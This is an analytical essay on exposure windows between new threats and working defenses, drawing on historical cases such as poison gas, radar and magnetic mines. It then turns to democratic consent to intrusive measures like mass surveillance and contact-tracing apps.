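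Keeping enough spares is difficult because large transformers are expensive and built for particular sites, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Unnoticed Component That Could Cripple America’s Grid*. At an average of 1.3 transformers per design, a utility with 50 transformers has about 38 designs and would need 38 spares to have one for each. If one design could serve 40 of the 50 sites, two spares would cover the loss of any two transformers at those sites. The utility would have to introduce that design gradually, but several utilities could share spares that fit many sites reasonably well.

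| Measure | Time to put in place | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery plans and practice in manual operation | Months | Needs enough trained staff |
| Separating control networks | Months at one site, up to three years across an industry | Repairs and suppliers still need connections |
| Installing a spare that is already in storage | Days to weeks | A wide attack can use up the spares |
| Buying a new large spare | Two to four years | Cost and custom designs |
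| Adding protective hardware to existing equipment | Up to five years under the storm rule, including a year for planning | Protects mainly against the threat engineers planned for |
| Replacing equipment as it wears out | About 40 years | Threats may change several times |

Recovery is a poor substitute for hardening when most of the damage happens in the first few hours. Replacing a dam's valve a week later doesn't help people who have already been flooded. A hospital's generator may have fuel for only a few days, so a spare transformer that takes four weeks to install comes too late unless fuel deliveries continue. Spares also fail if an attacker can destroy transformers faster than crews can replace them. Owners with limited money would probably do best to prepare for recovery across the whole system first, and save expensive hardening for the few places where even a short failure could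 kill many people.

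## What happened when attack and defense arrived close together in the past

Armies and navies have several times had to build a defense against a weapon an enemy was already using, and historians can date most of the steps. For each of the four weapons below, three dates matter: when an attacker could use it, when a defense first worked, and when that defense covered most of the people or ships at risk. The harm done between those dates gives some idea of how damaging the exposure window was.

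### Poison gas and masks

On 22 April 1915 German troops near Ypres, in Belgium, released chlorine and let the wind carry it over the Allied trenches. None of the soldiers there had anti-gas equipment, according to the Canadian War Museum's *Small-Box Respirator* (2014). The Allies had received some warning, but they scarcely believed the first reports of German preparations and took no serious notice of them, according to a medical editorial, *Gases in Modern Warfare* (1918).

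EBSCO's *Germany Uses Poison Gas Against Allied Troops* puts the chlorine released that day at over 400 tons, while most histories give between 150 and 170. Wartime reports claimed 5,000 deaths, but later historians' estimates are closer to 1,000. The Germans had not planned how to use the gap the gas opened in the Allied line, so they gained little from the surprise.

The first protection was quick to make but worked poorly. Canadian officers told their men to hold wet cloths over their faces. British volunteers sewed more than a million cotton pads, which reached the troops toward the end of April but failed wherever the gas was dense, according to a June 1915 report quoted by Scientific American. On 3 May the army issued 30,000 pads soaked in sodium bicarbonate, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Hypo Helmet*. In an attack on Hill 60 early that month, gas killed at least 148 British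 soldiers. Of these, 90 died before reaching a dressing station, according to the British official history, quoted in *Chemical weapons in World War I*.

Cluny Macpherson, a medical officer from Newfoundland, designed a better mask, a flannel hood soaked in chemicals with a window to see through. British and Canadian soldiers had it by 6 June according to Legion Magazine, while according to other accounts the whole British army in France had it only by 6 July. The exposure window for chlorine therefore lasted between six and eleven weeks.

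Even as a major industrial country, Britain took about twice as long to prepare its own gas attack as to equip its army with protective hoods. It first used chlorine on 25 September 1915, at Loos, where the wind blew some of the gas back over British troops. Jones, in *1915*, traces that disaster to Britain's confused response to the first German attacks.

The Germans then switched to phosgene, which can kill men who at first seem well, and used it against the British in December 1915. *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages* reports that phosgene killed a larger share of its victims than chlorine did. The British had expected phosgene and had treated their newer hoods with a chemical that gave some protection. The attack still caused about 1,000 casualties, including between 69 and 120 deaths, depending on the count.

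The small box respirator connected a face mask to a separate canister of filtering chemicals, so chemists could improve the filter without redesigning the mask. A timeline by the OPCW, the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, dates the respirator to April 1916. It became standard British equipment only in early 1917, more than a year after the phosgene attack.

Mustard gas followed in July 1917, and it burned skin as well as lungs and eyes. *Wisdom from the past* reprints a report by the army doctors Stack, Coombs and Rolfe on 67 of the first patients, 53 of whom had used their gas helmets. A mask doesn't protect the rest of the body, and men often didn't notice the gas in time to put one on. Mustard gas caused more than 100,000 British casualties but killed only a small fraction of them. No army had good protection for the whole body when the war ended.

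*Trauma-toxicology* puts the war's total at about 90,000 gas deaths and 1.3 million other casualties. Russians make up roughly 56,000 of the deaths in such totals, and Russian records are poor, so the real death toll could be much lower. *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* notes that gas never produced the breakthrough its users hoped for, and masks were part of the reason.

The time between new gases helped the defenders. Phosgene came eight months after chlorine, and mustard gas came 19 months after that. If German chemists had brought all three to the front in the spring of 1915, British soldiers would have had only cotton pads to protect them.

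### Bombers and radar

German airships and airplanes bombed London during the First World War, and by the 1930s many people expected the next war to open with the destruction of whole cities. On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a senior British minister and former prime minister, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through." Airminded (2007), a history blog, reproduces the full speech.

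Baldwin thought no country could afford enough fighters to find incoming bombers. The bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so the fighters defending a large town would have to search sectors of ten to hundreds of cubic miles, often full of cloud. He concluded that the only defense was to kill the enemy's civilians faster than the enemy killed one's own, and he hoped that governments would abolish air forces instead. But he also said that preparations took years, and that any government that failed to make them would be criminally negligent.

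Radar removed the need to search for aircraft. On 26 February 1935, Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins showed that radio waves could reveal an aircraft's position (Bushell, *Tracking radar*, 2019). The government had a £10,000 grant ready if the test succeeded (Bournemouth University, *Radar Recollections*). Using a BBC transmitter near Daventry, they followed a bomber for about eight miles (IET Archives, *28 February 2015 80th anniversary of the birth of British radar*, 2015). A bomber flying at 200 miles an hour covers that distance in under two and a half minutes, so the invention could not yet defend a city.

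The government authorized five radar stations, and the first, at Bawdsey on the east coast, was working by August 1936, according to Penley's *Early Radar History*. When war began in September 1939, there were about 20. They could detect high-flying aircraft up to 100 miles away, which gave fighters as much as half an hour to take off and climb.

The stations would have been of little use by themselves. Their distance measurements were usually accurate to within a mile, but their direction measurements could be wrong by up to 12 degrees, an error of more than ten miles at a distance of 50 miles. Distance measurements from two stations could fix an aircraft's position much more accurately, but somebody had to combine the reports within minutes.

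A group at Bawdsey began working on this problem in 1937 because Watson-Watt regarded reporting as part of the invention, according to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*. The stations telephoned their measurements to a "filter room," where staff compared them, removed duplicates and passed on a single estimate. Because the radar faced the sea, volunteer observers followed the bombers once they crossed the coast. Controllers then told the fighters by radio where to fly. Henry Tizard, a chemist who advised the government on air defense, had persuaded the air force to practice such interceptions at Biggin Hill, south of London. The results convinced him that the interceptions would work against mass daytime raids, according to Purbeck Radar, a museum trust.

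Britain had already done some of this in the First World War, when London used observers, telephones and a central control room against bombers. Some historians stress that the air force had been working on air defense all along, while others treat the victory of 1940 as a miracle of science. The first account fits the dates better, because the air force began practicing how to guide fighters when only one station was working.

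Britain's radar chain covered the south and east coasts about ten months before Germany attacked in strength in July 1940. By the end of October, Germany had lost roughly 1,700 to 1,900 aircraft, fewer than the 2,700 or so that British pilots had claimed, and the British fighter force had lost about 1,000. The exposure window was negative for daytime attacks, meaning the defense was in place before the attack, because Britain had started early. If Germany had been able to launch the same attack in the autumn of 1936, Britain would have had one radar station and little practice in using it.

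Baldwin was largely right about night bombing. The coastal radar could guide a fighter to within a few miles of a bomber, which was close enough in daylight but not in the dark. Night defense needed small radar sets inside the fighters and a new kind of ground radar that could follow aircraft over land, and few of either were working when Germany turned to night bombing in September 1940. British night fighters claimed to have shot down only a handful of bombers in January 1941 but nearly a hundred in May. By then the bombing had killed more than 40,000 civilians. It died down mainly because Germany moved its bombers east to attack the Soviet Union, and only partly because defenses had improved.

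### Magnetic mines

An ordinary mine explodes when a ship touches it. A magnetic mine lies on the seabed and explodes when it senses the magnetism of a steel hull passing above. Minesweepers used cables to cut ordinary mines loose, but the cables cannot reach a magnetic mine. Britain had laid magnetic mines itself in 1918. The British official history of the war at sea, in HyperWar's *The Sea Approaches and Coastal Waters*, quotes a 1919 naval report that urged experiments on ways to destroy them.

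Twenty years later Britain had done the research but bought none of the equipment. The navy first tried a magnetic sweep in July 1939, and it worked fairly well against British mines. But a sweep has to imitate the magnetic change that sets off the enemy's mine, and nobody in Britain knew what that was. The government had also refused to pay for a ship with a large magnet in its bow, calling it "unwarranted expenditure." When war began, every minesweeper in service could clear only ordinary mines.

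Ships began to sink off the east coast in the first week of the war. In mid-November, only one of the three deep channels into London was open. On 23 November, sailors recovered an intact mine that an aircraft had dropped on the mudflats at Shoeburyness, and Lieutenant-Commander Ouvry took it apart. He found that it responded to a change in the vertical part of a ship's magnetic field, while British mines used the horizontal part.

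Time's *World War Black Moons* quotes Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain saying, while ships were still sinking, that Britain knew the magnetic mine's secret and would soon master it. On 6 December, Winston Churchill, who headed the navy, told Parliament that work on countermeasures had been far advanced before the first magnetic mine was laid, according to Hansard (1939). That was true of the research, but the first four trawlers with an effective sweep did not start work until 28 March 1940. This was 126 days after the mine was recovered and nearly seven months after the first sinkings.

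| Period | Merchant ships sunk by mines of all kinds | Tons |
|---|---|---|
| September and October 1939 | 19 | 59,027 |
| November 1939 | 27 | 120,958 |
| December 1939 | 33 | 82,712 |
| January 1940 | 21 | 77,116 |
| February 1940 | 15 | 54,740 |
| March 1940 | 14 | 35,501 |

The figures for 1940 come from a later chapter of the same history on HyperWar. Mines sank 129 ships, totaling about 430,000 tons, in seven months. According to a note on HyperWar, such totals exclude neutral ships that Britain did not control. Churchill said that two thirds of the losses to magnetic mines were neutral ships, so the full toll may have been higher.

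Monthly losses had fallen by about 70 percent before the new sweepers started, so other things must have helped. The navy put out the coastal lights that German minelayers had used to find their way. Germany also ran short of magnetic mines. It had made only about 1,500 by the start of the war and laid 470 in the first three months. The official history describes this shortage as very lucky for Britain.

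Engineers also made ships harder for the mines to detect by running an electric current through a cable around the hull, which cancelled most of the ship's magnetic field. This was called degaussing. According to a March 1940 press report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, experts had developed it in about three months, hundreds of ships had it, and magnetic mines had damaged none of them. The perfect record deserves some doubt, because wartime censors had good reason to approve such a report. Churchill had said that more than 2,000 British ships were always at sea, so most were probably still unprotected.

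Fitting a ship with a degaussing cable took one to four days, according to Papers Past's *"De-gaussing" Ships in New Zealand*, which called the equipment extremely cheap for what it saved. IEEE-USA InSight describes the cables as expensive and says the navy also used a quicker method, dragging a live cable over the hull. The effect wore off, so crews had to repeat the treatment every four to six months. The official history compares the work for the whole fleet to arming every merchant ship.

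The Germans adapted within weeks of the first effective sweeps. In April 1940 the sweepers failed in some new minefields because the Germans had reversed the magnetic setting of some mines and added delay devices to others. The navy had to adjust its methods, but it could build on the ones it already had.

### Ballistic missiles

Germany fired the first ballistic missiles, the V-2s, at London in September 1944. They fell faster than sound, and nothing could shoot them down. They killed more than 2,700 people in Britain before Allied armies captured the launch areas the following spring.

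The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957. The United States was already developing a defense called Nike Zeus, and in 1962 one of its interceptors passed close enough to a test warhead to have destroyed it. But the system's radars could track only one target at a time. Analysts calculated that four missiles fired together would have a 90 percent chance of hitting a Zeus base. If the missiles had equal and independent chances of getting through, each had about a 44 percent chance, and eight fired together would succeed 99 percent of the time. The attacker could also add decoys, which cost far less than interceptors.

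Its successor, Nike-X, had radars that could follow many objects at once and a second, very fast interceptor for warheads that had already entered the atmosphere, where the air strips away light decoys. It was meant to protect cities against a full Soviet attack. But the Soviet Union kept building missiles, each of which required more interceptors, and the United States gave up the plan in 1967 because of its cost. It turned to Sentinel, a more limited defense against a small Chinese attack or an accidental launch, and then to Safeguard, which mainly protected American missile silos so that the United States could still retaliate after an attack.

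On 26 May 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each of them two defended sites, reduced to one in 1974. One reason was cost, and another was the danger that a shield could encourage its owner to strike first. The only Safeguard site operated for a few months in 1975 and 1976. The United States left the treaty in 2002 and then built a national defense designed for small attacks.

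Cities never got widespread protection from nuclear missiles, so their exposure window has lasted more than 60 years. Governments have relied on deterrence, the threat to retaliate against whoever attacks, and no nuclear missile has struck a city. That record is encouraging, but it can't show how large the risk was in any year.

### What made some defenses quick

| Threat | Attack usable | Defense worked | Most at risk covered |
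|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | April 1915 | June 1915 | June or July 1915 |
| Mustard gas | July 1917 | Only for lungs and eyes | Not before the war ended |
| Bombers by day | July 1940, in strength | 1936 to 1939 | September 1939 |
| Bombers by night | September 1940, in strength | Spring 1941, partly | Not before the main bombing ended |
| Magnetic mines | September 1939 | Early 1940 | Probably after March 1940 |
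| Long-range nuclear missiles | About 1959 | Only against small attacks | Never |

Defenders succeeded fastest when they understood the weapon well. Chlorine was a common industrial chemical, so doctors and chemists soon identified the gas. The recovery of a magnetic mine at Shoeburyness replaced weeks of guessing, but it helped only because the navy had already studied magnetic sweeps. American engineers could test interceptors against their own missiles, but they could only guess what decoys a Soviet attack would include.

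A single authority could also order people to use the defense, as an army can order every soldier to carry a mask. The British navy closed part of the Thames approaches to traffic at night and put out the lights on the same day, without having to persuade each shipowner. Factories were already working for the war, although degaussing still put heavy demands on cable makers and overburdened shipyards.

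Defense was also easier when a few installations could protect many people. About 20 radar stations and a few control rooms served all of southern and eastern England. Workers could treat the thousands of merchant ships when they came into port. Missile defense lacked this advantage because it had to guard every large city, while an attacker could choose which one to strike.

Britain equipped nearly its whole population in advance, giving out about 38 million gas masks by September 1939. Germany never used gas against British cities, perhaps because it feared retaliation, so nobody found out how well the masks would have worked. The program took years of peacetime manufacturing, which makes it a better comparison for a respirator stockpile than the hurried work of 1915.

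People accepted danger and disruption when they could see the attack. A member of Parliament said in the same debate as Churchill's speech that 1,500 fishermen volunteered within hours when the navy asked for help sweeping mines. According to the official history of Britain's home defense, on HyperWar, the public in the summer of 1940 preferred almost any sacrifice to defeat. Neither case is much evidence of what people would accept while a threat is still a forecast.

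Speed also had a drawback. The million cotton pads of April 1915 reached the front within days, but they did not protect the men who relied on them in dense gas. Counting the pads issued would have overstated how well the troops were protected.

### Why these cases are a limited guide

Four weapons are far too few to support a general rule, and people remember these four because something dramatic happened. The warnings about gas and magnetic mines that officials ignored are easy to find in hindsight, but nobody keeps a similar list of warnings about weapons that never appeared. Early preparation therefore looks like an easier decision than it was. Defenses recovered against gas and mines, which fits Tabarrok's claim that the balance rarely changes, but missiles and night bombing fit it less well.

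The speed of research also varied less in these episodes than it would under compression. Wartime governments hurried inventors, factories and shipyards at the same time, so the episodes provide little evidence about what happens when research alone becomes ten times faster. The mine campaign comes closest to that case, since scientists understood the weapon in November and the first effective sweepers sailed in March.

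The attackers were also states. They needed factories to make gas, mines and bombers, and they ran out of these weapons. Their enemies knew who they were and could bomb, blockade or threaten them in return. Deterrence, the only answer anyone found to long-range missiles, depends on knowing whom to punish, and a small group that releases a pathogen in secret might never be identified.

Finally, the harm from these weapons grew slowly enough for a country to survive while it learned. Seven months of mines sank shipping equal to about 2 percent of Britain's merchant fleet, because each mine could sink at most one ship. After a mine was captured, the navy took 18 weeks to get four minesweeping trawlers working. By comparison, infections that double every week grow from a single case to more than a million in 20 weeks unless something slows the spread.

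## Can the public consent to intrusive defenses in time?

British fishermen volunteered to sweep mines in 1939 because ships were already sinking. Some defenses against future threats would require more of people and might have to start before anyone has seen an attack. A vaccine mandate, for example, requires millions of people to accept an injection or a penalty, while installing an air filter takes only money and an electrician.

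Mass surveillance, used to find people preparing an attack, is the most intrusive of these defenses. Identity checks can limit who may use a powerful AI model or order synthetic DNA. Emergency powers over networks let officials order a company to disconnect its computers. All three give some people power over others who have done nothing wrong.

Here, the public consents to a defense when elected representatives authorize it under rules that courts can enforce and enough people then comply, even if some disagree. Authorization and compliance both take time, which adds to the deployment lag.

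### Watching everyone to stop a few

The most extreme proposal comes from Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis." Because deterrence would not stop everyone, he considers preventive policing, in which states catch attackers while they are still preparing. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record constantly. AI would analyze the recordings and flag anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculated that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

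False alarms could be a bigger obstacle than the price. Suppose one person in a million is a would-be attacker and the AI correctly flags 99 percent of them. If it wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other people, it flags about 1,000 innocent people for every attacker it finds. Bostrom thinks that after an attack had destroyed a few cities, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. Even to reach that ratio, the AI could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 10,000.

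Bostrom doesn't recommend the system outright. He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance." He treats the danger as one reason in its favor, to be weighed against other considerations that he leaves aside. Critics sometimes miss this distinction. The essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* attacks the proposal, but its author conceded to a reader that some of the wording had been sloppy on this point.

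Bostrom's argument about timing is harder to dismiss. A surveillance system like this would take many years to build, but an attack might come with only hours or days of warning. A government could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but a later government might then turn it on its own citizens. Bostrom suggests reducing that danger by requiring several independent bodies to approve any use. He also thinks that starting carefully, before any crisis, might prevent a worse project begun in a panic.

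Hobson and Corry (*Existential security*, 2023) doubt that emergency measures on this scale would stay limited. A government can end its emergency powers when a particular enemy surrenders, but a dangerous invention always remains possible. Somebody would also have to decide what protecting humanity requires, and Hobson and Corry fear that a global security elite would present its own interests as everyone's.

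Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* adds that repression may drive more people to want destruction. Its main illustration is a character in a novel, which is weak evidence. By Bostrom's reasoning, doubling the number of willing attackers would also raise the risk only slightly. Ćirković also suggests mapping which technologies are likely to follow from existing ones. This may be more useful here because it could give legislatures more time to debate.

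A defense can become a tool of domination. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) want researchers to account for the dangers of exceptional measures against catastrophe. In a later version, they point out that climate scientists already count the risks of a response as part of the total risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how a government could overreact to the threat of AI misuse with intense surveillance, which could lead to a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

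Democracies have already misused much weaker tools. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) cites phone hacking against opposition politicians in Greece and the use of Pegasus spyware against civil society groups in Poland. The political scientist Steven Feldstein, quoted in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), finds that even democracies with strong oversight often fail to protect rights in their surveillance programs.

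AI also removes a practical limit on abuse. In 1989, East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people to watch roughly 16 million. A government that needs so many employees has to worry that some will leak or refuse orders. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI greatly reduces the labor and cost of surveillance on this scale, so future rulers would depend on fewer people.

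### What deliberation is for

Debate gives people who know about a problem time to find mistakes in the proposed solution. It can also make the losing side more willing to comply, and it lets opponents insist on limits before officials acquire a new power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to illustrate the danger of haste. If history had run ten times faster, the crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks."

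But Kennedy's group met in secret, so the example shows the value of time to think more than the value of public debate. Legislatures need time for both. Scheuerman, in *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002), explains that liberal political theorists have long expected legislatures to be slow and executives fast. Alexander Hamilton thought quick decisions in a legislature did more harm than good, because disagreement there helps people think carefully. When events speed up, this division of labor favors presidents and prime ministers and gives them a reason to exaggerate a crisis, or even to manufacture one.

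Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* likewise describes governments sidelining parliaments and courts because they delay decisions. But the evidence for a general trend is thin. Scheuerman himself wrote that only systematic research could confirm it, and van Kersbergen, in *SLOMODEMO proposal*, says theories of social acceleration lack causal and empirical precision.

Scheuerman also questions whether deliberation has to be slow. Hamilton's colleagues spent weeks traveling to meet, while people can now exchange views instantly. Faster communication makes some of the traditional delay avoidable, though it doesn't help anyone read a complicated bill faster. The modern executive branch may also be slow, because it is a large bureaucracy.

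Vaccine mandates show that both delay and haste can do harm. Austria announced a general COVID-19 vaccine mandate on 19 November 2021, days before scientists reported the Omicron variant. The law took effect 78 days after the announcement. The government suspended it in March 2022, before issuing any fines, because Omicron had made the mandate hard to justify, and parliament repealed it that summer. A faster law would have covered more of the earlier wave, but a law tied to hospital pressure or to how well the vaccine worked would have been easier to adjust.

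Milder pressure sometimes worked quickly. In July 2021, France announced that people would need a health pass to enter cafés and trains, and they booked more than 900,000 vaccinations in a day. A recent negative test also counted, so the pass left people a choice. Mills and Rüttenauer (2022) compared six countries that introduced such certificates with similar countries that had not, and found that vaccination rose in France, Israel, Italy and Switzerland but not in Germany or Denmark. The effect was generally larger where fewer people were already vaccinated. These results show that many people will comply with a rule, but some of them may resent it and trust the next one less.

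People may also put up with a defense without agreeing to it, and a government could mistake their resignation for support. *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026) reports on a citizens' panel about a technology that can use fiber-optic cables to detect movement nearby. Some panelists feared it would be much harder to control once it was in place. Others thought it added little to existing surveillance, or that more surveillance was coming anyway.

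### Telephone records after September 2001

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The House had passed it by 357 to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. As a safeguard, Congress set 16 of the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005 unless it renewed them. One of these, Section 215, let the FBI ask a secret court for business records relevant to a terrorism investigation.

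The National Security Agency (NSA) used this power to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2001 | The NSA begins bulk collection on the president's authority alone |
| May 2006 | The secret court accepts Section 215 as the program's legal basis |
| June 2013 | The Guardian reveals the program, using documents from Edward Snowden |
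| December 2013 | One federal judge finds it probably unconstitutional and another finds it lawful |
| May 2015 | An appeals court rules that Section 215 never authorized it |
| June 2015 | Section 215 briefly lapses, and Congress bans bulk collection |
| November 2015 | Bulk collection ends |
| March 2020 | Section 215 expires |

Congress extended Section 215 seven times before the disclosure in 2013. The expiry dates forced repeated votes, but the public and many members of Congress didn't know how the government was using the law. After the disclosure, the next expiry date gave opponents bargaining power. Bulk collection, which secrecy had protected for nearly 12 years, ended about two and a half years after the public learned of it.

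Secrecy also hid mistakes. In 2009 the government told the court that the NSA had been checking new records every day against a list of 17,835 telephone numbers. Only 1,935 met the standard of suspicion the court required.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed the program in January 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Supporters replied that the records could quickly show when a foreign plot had no American contacts. Two of the board's five members opposed its recommendation to end the program.

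After 2015, telephone companies kept the records and the NSA requested only those linked to particular suspects. The board later found that this narrower program had cost about $100 million over four years, and that only two of its intelligence reports gave the FBI information it didn't already have. These findings show that a government can keep an intrusive defense for years without good evidence that it works. They concern only telephone records, so they don't show that the act's other powers were useless.

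### Contact-tracing apps

Contact-tracing apps raised the same problem in 2020, but people could compare different designs. In most designs, nearby phones exchanged random codes by Bluetooth. In a centralized design, an infected person's phone sent the codes it had collected to a government server, which worked out whom to warn. In a decentralized design, the server published only the infected person's own codes, and every phone checked privately whether it had received any of them.

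| App | Design | Uptake | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether, Singapore | Centralized | About 78 percent of residents by January 2021 | Officials said that, with a check-in system, it cut tracing from four days to under a day and a half |
| COVIDSafe, in New South Wales, Australia | Centralized | 22 percent of the cases studied | Found 17 close contacts that human tracers had missed in about six months |
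| NHS COVID-19, England and Wales | Decentralized | 28 percent of the population | Prevented an estimated 284,000 to 594,000 infections in three months |

The Australian figures come from Vogt and colleagues (2022) and the British ones from Wymant and colleagues (2021). The British estimate is uncertain because areas with more app users may also have had more cautious residents, although the researchers compared neighboring areas to reduce this problem. Britain also had far more infections than New South Wales, which gave its app many more chances to help. The comparison shows that a privacy-preserving app can be useful, but for these reasons it doesn't prove that decentralized apps prevent more infections.

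Uptake matters more for these apps than for most defenses because both people in an encounter need one. If people mix evenly, 28 percent uptake covers about 8 percent of encounters, while 78 percent covers about 61 percent. Singapore reached its high uptake partly by announcing that people would need the app or a wearable token to enter many public places.

Singapore had also told people it would use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021 it disclosed that police could get the data for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. Parliament passed a law the next month limiting police use to serious crimes. With a decentralized app, there would have been much less data for police to request.

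Skipping the debate over privacy would not have saved Britain much time. The government first tested a centralized contact-tracing app, which often failed to detect iPhones because Apple restricted how apps could use Bluetooth in the background. The government abandoned that app in June 2020 and launched a decentralized one on 24 September, 257 days after scientists published the virus's genome. Apple and Google had released tools for decentralized apps in May. The companies chose a design that protected privacy, though no electorate had asked them to.

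### Saving time without skipping consent

If a legislature needs 18 months to debate a defense and officials need another 12 to install it, people wait 30 months for protection. Finishing the debate before the threat appears cuts the wait to 12 months. The European Union debated police use of live facial recognition in public places in advance. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its rules on this use took effect almost four years later, in February 2025. They ban most police use but let countries allow it for purposes such as stopping an imminent terrorist attack. Police normally need approval from a court or an independent authority first. Because the rules are already in place, police can start immediately in an emergency, but they must request approval within 24 hours, and must stop and delete the data if it is refused.

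Other laws tie duties or powers to a defined event. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It doesn't let the state take control of a model. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would go further by letting ministers order essential services to take specific steps, such as isolating a high-risk system, when a cyber threat endangers national security.

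Debating an emergency law and its trigger in advance can't guarantee restraint if the government can use other laws with looser limits. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 allows sweeping emergency regulations, but they lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. During COVID-19, ministers relied instead on an older public health law and a new act that Parliament passed in less than a week.

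Expiry dates have a mixed record too. The national emergency that the United States declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force because presidents renew it every year. An expiry date can also end a useful defense by accident. A 2015 law protecting companies from lawsuits for sharing information about cyberattacks lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it. Expiry dates probably work best if, well before the renewal vote, the government has to publish how it used the power, so that legislators have a record to judge.

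Independent auditors can supply that evidence, but only if the government can't easily dismiss them. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the board that had reviewed the telephone program, leaving the board without a quorum. Auditors should also start work on the day a program begins. The board's first report on telephone records came more than 12 years after collection began.

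Less intrusive defenses save time because people have less to object to. Wastewater sequencing can detect outbreaks without identifying anyone, and checks on a few dangerous tools affect far fewer people than cameras that monitor everyone. Bostrom suggests starting with background checks in certain laboratories and stricter identity checks for buyers of biological supplies. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 would require sellers of risky synthetic DNA to screen both orders and customers. Such measures won't stop an attacker who needs only common materials, the case that led Bostrom to consider mass surveillance.

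Legislatures could also let some rules change faster than others. Scheuerman describes political theorist Andrew Arato's proposal to make political institutions easier to amend while keeping basic rights hard to change. A DNA screening law could similarly let a regulator add a dangerous sequence to the screening list overnight, but require a new vote before the police could use customers' records for anything else.

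AI may help with the debate itself. Tessler and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to read a small group's opinions and write a statement the whole group could support. In experiments with thousands of British participants, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. In Taiwan, about 450 citizens discussed fraudulent online advertisements in March 2024, in small video meetings with an automated moderator. In July the legislature passed a law requiring platforms to verify who pays for advertisements. The meetings may not have caused the law, but they show that public deliberation can fit into a few months.

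*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building and testing such tools before they become urgent. Legislators would still have to vote and courts would still have to conduct their reviews, and people would need reason to trust that the AI had summarized their views fairly. A government that introduced the tools during an emergency would have to win that trust while asking for new powers.
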